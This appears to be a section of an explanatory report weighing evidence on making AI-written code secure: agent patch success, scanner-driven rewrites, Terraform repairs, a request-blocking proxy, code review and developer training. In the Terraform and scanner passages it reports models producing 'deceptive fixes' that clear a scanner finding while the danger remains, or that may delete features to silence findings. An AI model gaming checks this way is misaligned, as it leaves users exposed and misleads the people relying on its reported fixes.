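Five of the 46 official patches, written by human maintainers, failed at least one test. The maintainers' success rate was therefore 89%, about ten points above Claude Code's. One failure was in OpenEMR, a program for running medical practices. To stop patients from opening other people's appointments, the patch searched for the requested appointment in the patient's own list. The search returned a position in the list, starting from zero, and the code treated zero as "not found". Patients could therefore be refused access to the first appointment in their own list, and the mistake lasted almost two years.

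The comparison may overstate the models' ability. The researchers cut off internet access during the test, but many of these flaws date from 2022 and 2023, so the official patches could already have been in the models' training data.

A flaw must be found before it can be repaired, so the error rates of the two steps compound. If a tool found 63% of an application's access-control flaws, as ABSENTIA did, and an agent repaired 79% of those, together they would fix about half (0.63 × 0.79 = 0.50). This is only a rough estimate, because the two rates were measured on different flaws.

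AI systems did worse on a broader type of flaw. *SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of repair system and model on 161 defects that exposed sensitive information, such as a password written to a log or a device's location shown to another user. The best combination repaired 39.1% of the defects. In 62.1% of all failed attempts, the system produced a valid patch that left the information exposed. The systems started from an ordinary bug report rather than instructions for an attack, which may partly explain the lower success rate.

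### Rewriting code until the scanner is satisfied

Many tools scan new code and send the results back to the model that wrote it. Surikov tested such a pipeline in August 2026 (*Securing AI-Generated Code*, 2026). Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that tend to produce security mistakes. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the flaws while another model reviewed the code. The pipeline added examples of real vulnerabilities and advice on safe coding to the review. The model that wrote the program then rewrote it, and the scanners counted the flaws again. In a second version, the rewriting model also received the scanners' original findings.

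| Model | Findings per program at first | After a rewrite based on the review | After a rewrite based on the review and the scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Average | 1.34 | 0.78 (42% fewer) | 0.58 (57% fewer) |

Each model went through each version ten times, so the drop in findings is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear how much safer the programs became, because in the second version the model rewrote them using findings from the same scanners that then checked the result. Surikov didn't measure whether the rewritten programs still worked, and a model can clear a finding by deleting the feature that caused it. Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites introduced at least one new type of finding.

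The trial also has no group in which the model rewrote its program without any review, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone. However, Deng and colleagues saw little benefit when they asked an agent to check its own work. The tasks cover nine types of weakness, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, but not a missing ownership check like the one on Ben's invoice page.

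### Terraform repairs that clear a warning

*TerraProbe* examines what lies behind a cleared warning in cloud templates. Alsaid and colleagues gave each of three models a Terraform file and one finding from the scanner Checkov, and asked for the smallest patch that would fix it. They used 68 real templates from GitHub and 28 in which they had planted one flaw. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, their main model, were:

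| Check on the repaired template | Passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The original finding is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov has no findings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform can work out a plan of what it would create | 38 (39.6%) |
| The plan can be compared with the one from before the repair | 37 (38.5%) |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results, and all three models are now well behind the best.

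The two low rates understate how well the model repaired the templates. The researchers told the model to fix one finding and leave everything else alone, so a template that began with several findings would fail the second check even after a perfect repair. Many of the real templates also couldn't produce a plan before the repair, because the test environment lacked things they depended on. When the researchers supplied what was missing, the number of real templates that reached the last check rose from 14 to 45.

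People then read the repairs that had reached the last check. All 23 repairs of planted flaws were sound. They classed ten of the 14 repairs of real templates as "deceptive fixes", in which the finding disappeared but the danger remained. The term describes the result and doesn't mean that the model intended to deceive. The other two models had nine and eight deceptive fixes out of 14.

These rates of 57% to 71% are probably too high for real templates in general. In the rerun with the gaps filled, people assessed 31 repairs and found no deceptive fixes. If those repairs were for the 31 additional templates, the overall rate for the main model was 10 out of 45, or 22%.

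There is also some doubt about the ten cases. Nine involve a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for unrestricted permissions. But Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a rule with a matching number, APPSEC2_AWS_11, as a low-severity check for missing network logs. If the two are the same rule, the nine repairs removed a warning about missing logs, and any broad permissions were a separate problem.

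The general risk also appeared outside those nine cases, in an earlier experiment by Low and colleagues that Alsaid and colleagues cite. GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but about a fifth of the apparent successes either were invalid templates or did not address the actual problem.

### Checks that block a deployment

A scan helps only if somebody acts on it. A deployment gate removes that choice by blocking any change that breaks a policy. If Nadia's agent wrote a template that opened her backups to everyone, a gate could find the public grant in Terraform's plan and stop the deployment before the bucket became public. Amazon's block on public S3 buckets works much the same way, except that AWS runs it.

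Alsaid and colleagues recommend three such checks: compare the plans from before and after a repair, simulate the permissions that would result, and require a person to approve changes to powerful accounts. They didn't test these checks in a working company. In their results, a gate that only required the original finding to disappear would have accepted 80 of the 96 repairs, including the ten deceptive ones. A gate that also required a working plan would have rejected more than half of those 80, many only because of the test environment, but would still have accepted the ten deceptive ones.

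Companies that have gates may not use them consistently. According to Alsaid and colleagues, practitioner surveys by Guerriero and colleagues found that teams apply automated quality checks unevenly, with the largest gaps just before deployment. A gate also enforces only the rules someone has written for it. A rule such as "no public buckets" is easy to write once for a whole company, but one such as "customers may read only their own invoices" needs separate work in each application.

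### Blocking forbidden requests at run time

Another option is to block the requests that would exploit faulty code, without changing the code itself. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between an application and its visitors and inspects each request. When Ben requests invoice 1042, the proxy identifies him from his login token, looks up the invoice's owner in the shop's database, and blocks the request because the invoice belongs to someone else.

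Ndebugre tested BACGuard on three deliberately vulnerable practice applications and three real ones with known flaws. The fullest results are for one of the practice applications:

| Protection | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary web application firewall | 40% | 25% |
| BACGuard | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary firewall checks requests for suspicious text. Ben's request for invoice 1042 has the same form as his request for 1041, so it contains nothing for the firewall to flag.

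The 100% is less certain than it seems, because the 150 attacks on this application were five attacks repeated 30 times. The tests on all six applications used only 14 different attacks. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, which they weren't, blocking 14 out of 14 would be consistent with a true blocking rate as low as about 81%. BACGuard also blocked five requests that exploited a single flaw in a seventh application, which Ndebugre hadn't used during development.

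BACGuard let through all 1,732 legitimate requests in a larger test, but scripts generated those requests, and real users make more unusual ones. Shared records are particularly difficult to handle. In a trial with invented databases, a simple rule that only owners may see a record wrongly blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGuard avoids this by looking for data showing that a record has been shared and leaving unclear cases to the application. However, if the application has the flaw in one of those unclear cases, the proxy won't stop an attack.

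When Ndebugre gave an ordinary policy engine the same facts about users and owners that BACGuard's language model had, the engine made the same decisions about incoming requests. The language model mattered only for spotting private data in outgoing replies. The useful part of BACGuard is therefore the lookup of who owns what, which a row-level security policy does inside the database. For an application like Nadia's, writing the right policy would probably be simpler than running a proxy, and a proxy couldn't protect a database that browsers reach directly.

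### What human reviewers catch

*Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which about 150 developers reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities. Of the developers, 37% found the one involving sensitive information, and 53% found the other, the use of MD5, an outdated hash function. About four in ten found neither.

Participants whom the researchers told to concentrate on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than those who simply received the code to review, according to the paper. The figure comes from a statistical model and is probably an odds ratio. In that case, if 30% of reviewers without the security instruction found a flaw, about 77% of those with it would. Several of those who missed a flaw had been thinking about readability or structure, and three didn't consider security their responsibility. One assumed that a separate security assessment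 would follow.

An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), also found that prompting developers to look for a security problem significantly increased detection. The instruction is therefore one of the better-supported measures, and it takes almost no effort to add. Like the single sentence about security that improved agents' code, it drew out relevant knowledge that went unused without a prompt.

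Both experiments predate coding agents, and neither varied who wrote the code or how much there was to review. So they can't show whether reviewers are less careful with AI-written code, or whether they miss more flaws when agents send them more changes. Surikov argues that AI code arrives faster than reviewers can absorb it and that developers trust it too much, but the pipeline trial had no human reviewers. Chen and Stratton's firms spent longer on reviews after adopting agents, which suggests strain but doesn't show whether reviewers missed more flaws.

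*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) comes closer to current practice. It ran Semgrep over 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents and compared the findings with each request's outcome. Requests from the coding tool Cursor that contained findings were more likely to be still open than accepted or rejected. Reviewers may have noticed a problem and hesitated, or they may not have looked yet. The study can't give a detection rate, because nobody planted flaws or established which findings were real. One of the most common findings was a search pattern that can run very slowly, which might make a site unavailable but wouldn't expose its data.

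A missing ownership check may be harder for reviewers to notice than either planted flaw in *Less is More*. MD5 appears in the code by name, and one participant said that was why they found it. On Ben's invoice page, a reviewer has to think of a check that isn't in the code. A specific question, such as "who may see this record, and which line enforces it?", might help reviewers for the same reason ABSENTIA's route-by-route procedure helped a model.

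### What training developers achieves

Companies also train developers to write safer code, but there is little evidence that this works. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) notes that empirical research on security awareness in software development was scarce. It also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that fewer than half of developers can spot a vulnerability. This is his opinion, but the detection rates of 37% and 53% in *Less is More* roughly match it.

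*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024) tested whether junior developers learn from a tool that finds flaws and explains their causes. Those who had used the tool later did better at securing some kinds of code. They improved more on missing checks of user input than on memory errors, perhaps because repairs for missing checks follow a simple pattern. The test used individual functions, so it doesn't show whether the developers' everyday work became safer. It also doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

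Training courses are often short. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) plans an experiment with two training sessions a week apart, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on fixing them. It describes this as typical of professional courses, while training in the related field of threat analysis can last several hours or even days. A good result after a week would be weak evidence of a developer's habits a year later.

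Developers also do not always apply what they know about security. Jost and colleagues summarise experiments on password storage by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which developers who understood the concepts did not always write a secure solution. In another experiment, by Acar and colleagues, 54 Android developers completed tasks with different sources of help. Those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. The source developers consult may therefore matter as much as what they remember from a course, and many now consult a coding assistant.

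None of these experiments trained people to supervise an agent. A course on preventing SQL injection is less useful if the agent already prevents it. A developer who directs agents may gain more from learning to state who should have access to what, because an agent can't find that in the code. Nadia won't take a course for programmers.

### Fewer findings or fewer exposed systems

Most of these trials don't measure whether strangers can reach less data. Suppose a company has 100 applications with ten scanner findings each, and in 20 of the applications one finding is a customer table open to the public. A repair tool that fixed everything except those tables would cut the findings from 1,000 to 20, a 98% reduction, and leave all 20 tables open. Fixing only the tables would remove all of those exposures but cut the findings by 2%.

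Tests that attack a running application are therefore better evidence than scanner counts. Evidence is also stronger if it covers many different flaws and includes a comparison group. By these standards, the measures rank roughly as follows:

| Measure, strongest evidence first | Evidence | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repair reported access-control flaws | 46 real flaws, three attempts each (Liu and colleagues) | Attacks failed on test copies, and legitimate use still worked |
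| Reviewers receive an instruction to look for security flaws | About 150 developers and two planted flaws (*Less is More*), plus a similar earlier result | Reviewers noticed more flaws |
| A model audits every route | 30 real flaws, checked against repaired versions (Duarte and colleagues) | The tool reported more flaws, along with many false alarms |
| A proxy blocks forbidden requests | 14 different attacks on six applications (Ndebugre) | Attacks failed on test copies |
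| A model rewrites code after a scan | 26 tasks and four models (Surikov) | Scanners reported fewer findings |
| Developers receive security training | Tests on individual functions (*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code*) | Developers secured some kinds of code better |

Alsaid and colleagues recommend deployment gates, but their recommendation is untested, so gates can't be included in this ranking. A gate that refuses public buckets could still prevent more exposures than anything in the table, because it acts on the live setting and doesn't rely on anyone reading a report.

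None of the trials in the table counted exposed systems before and after a company adopted the measure. There is some such evidence for changes to platform defaults, such as the fall in public Azure containers among Datadog's customers. A company could collect similar evidence for a scanner or a gate by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams and having outsiders test the live applications of both groups a few months later.
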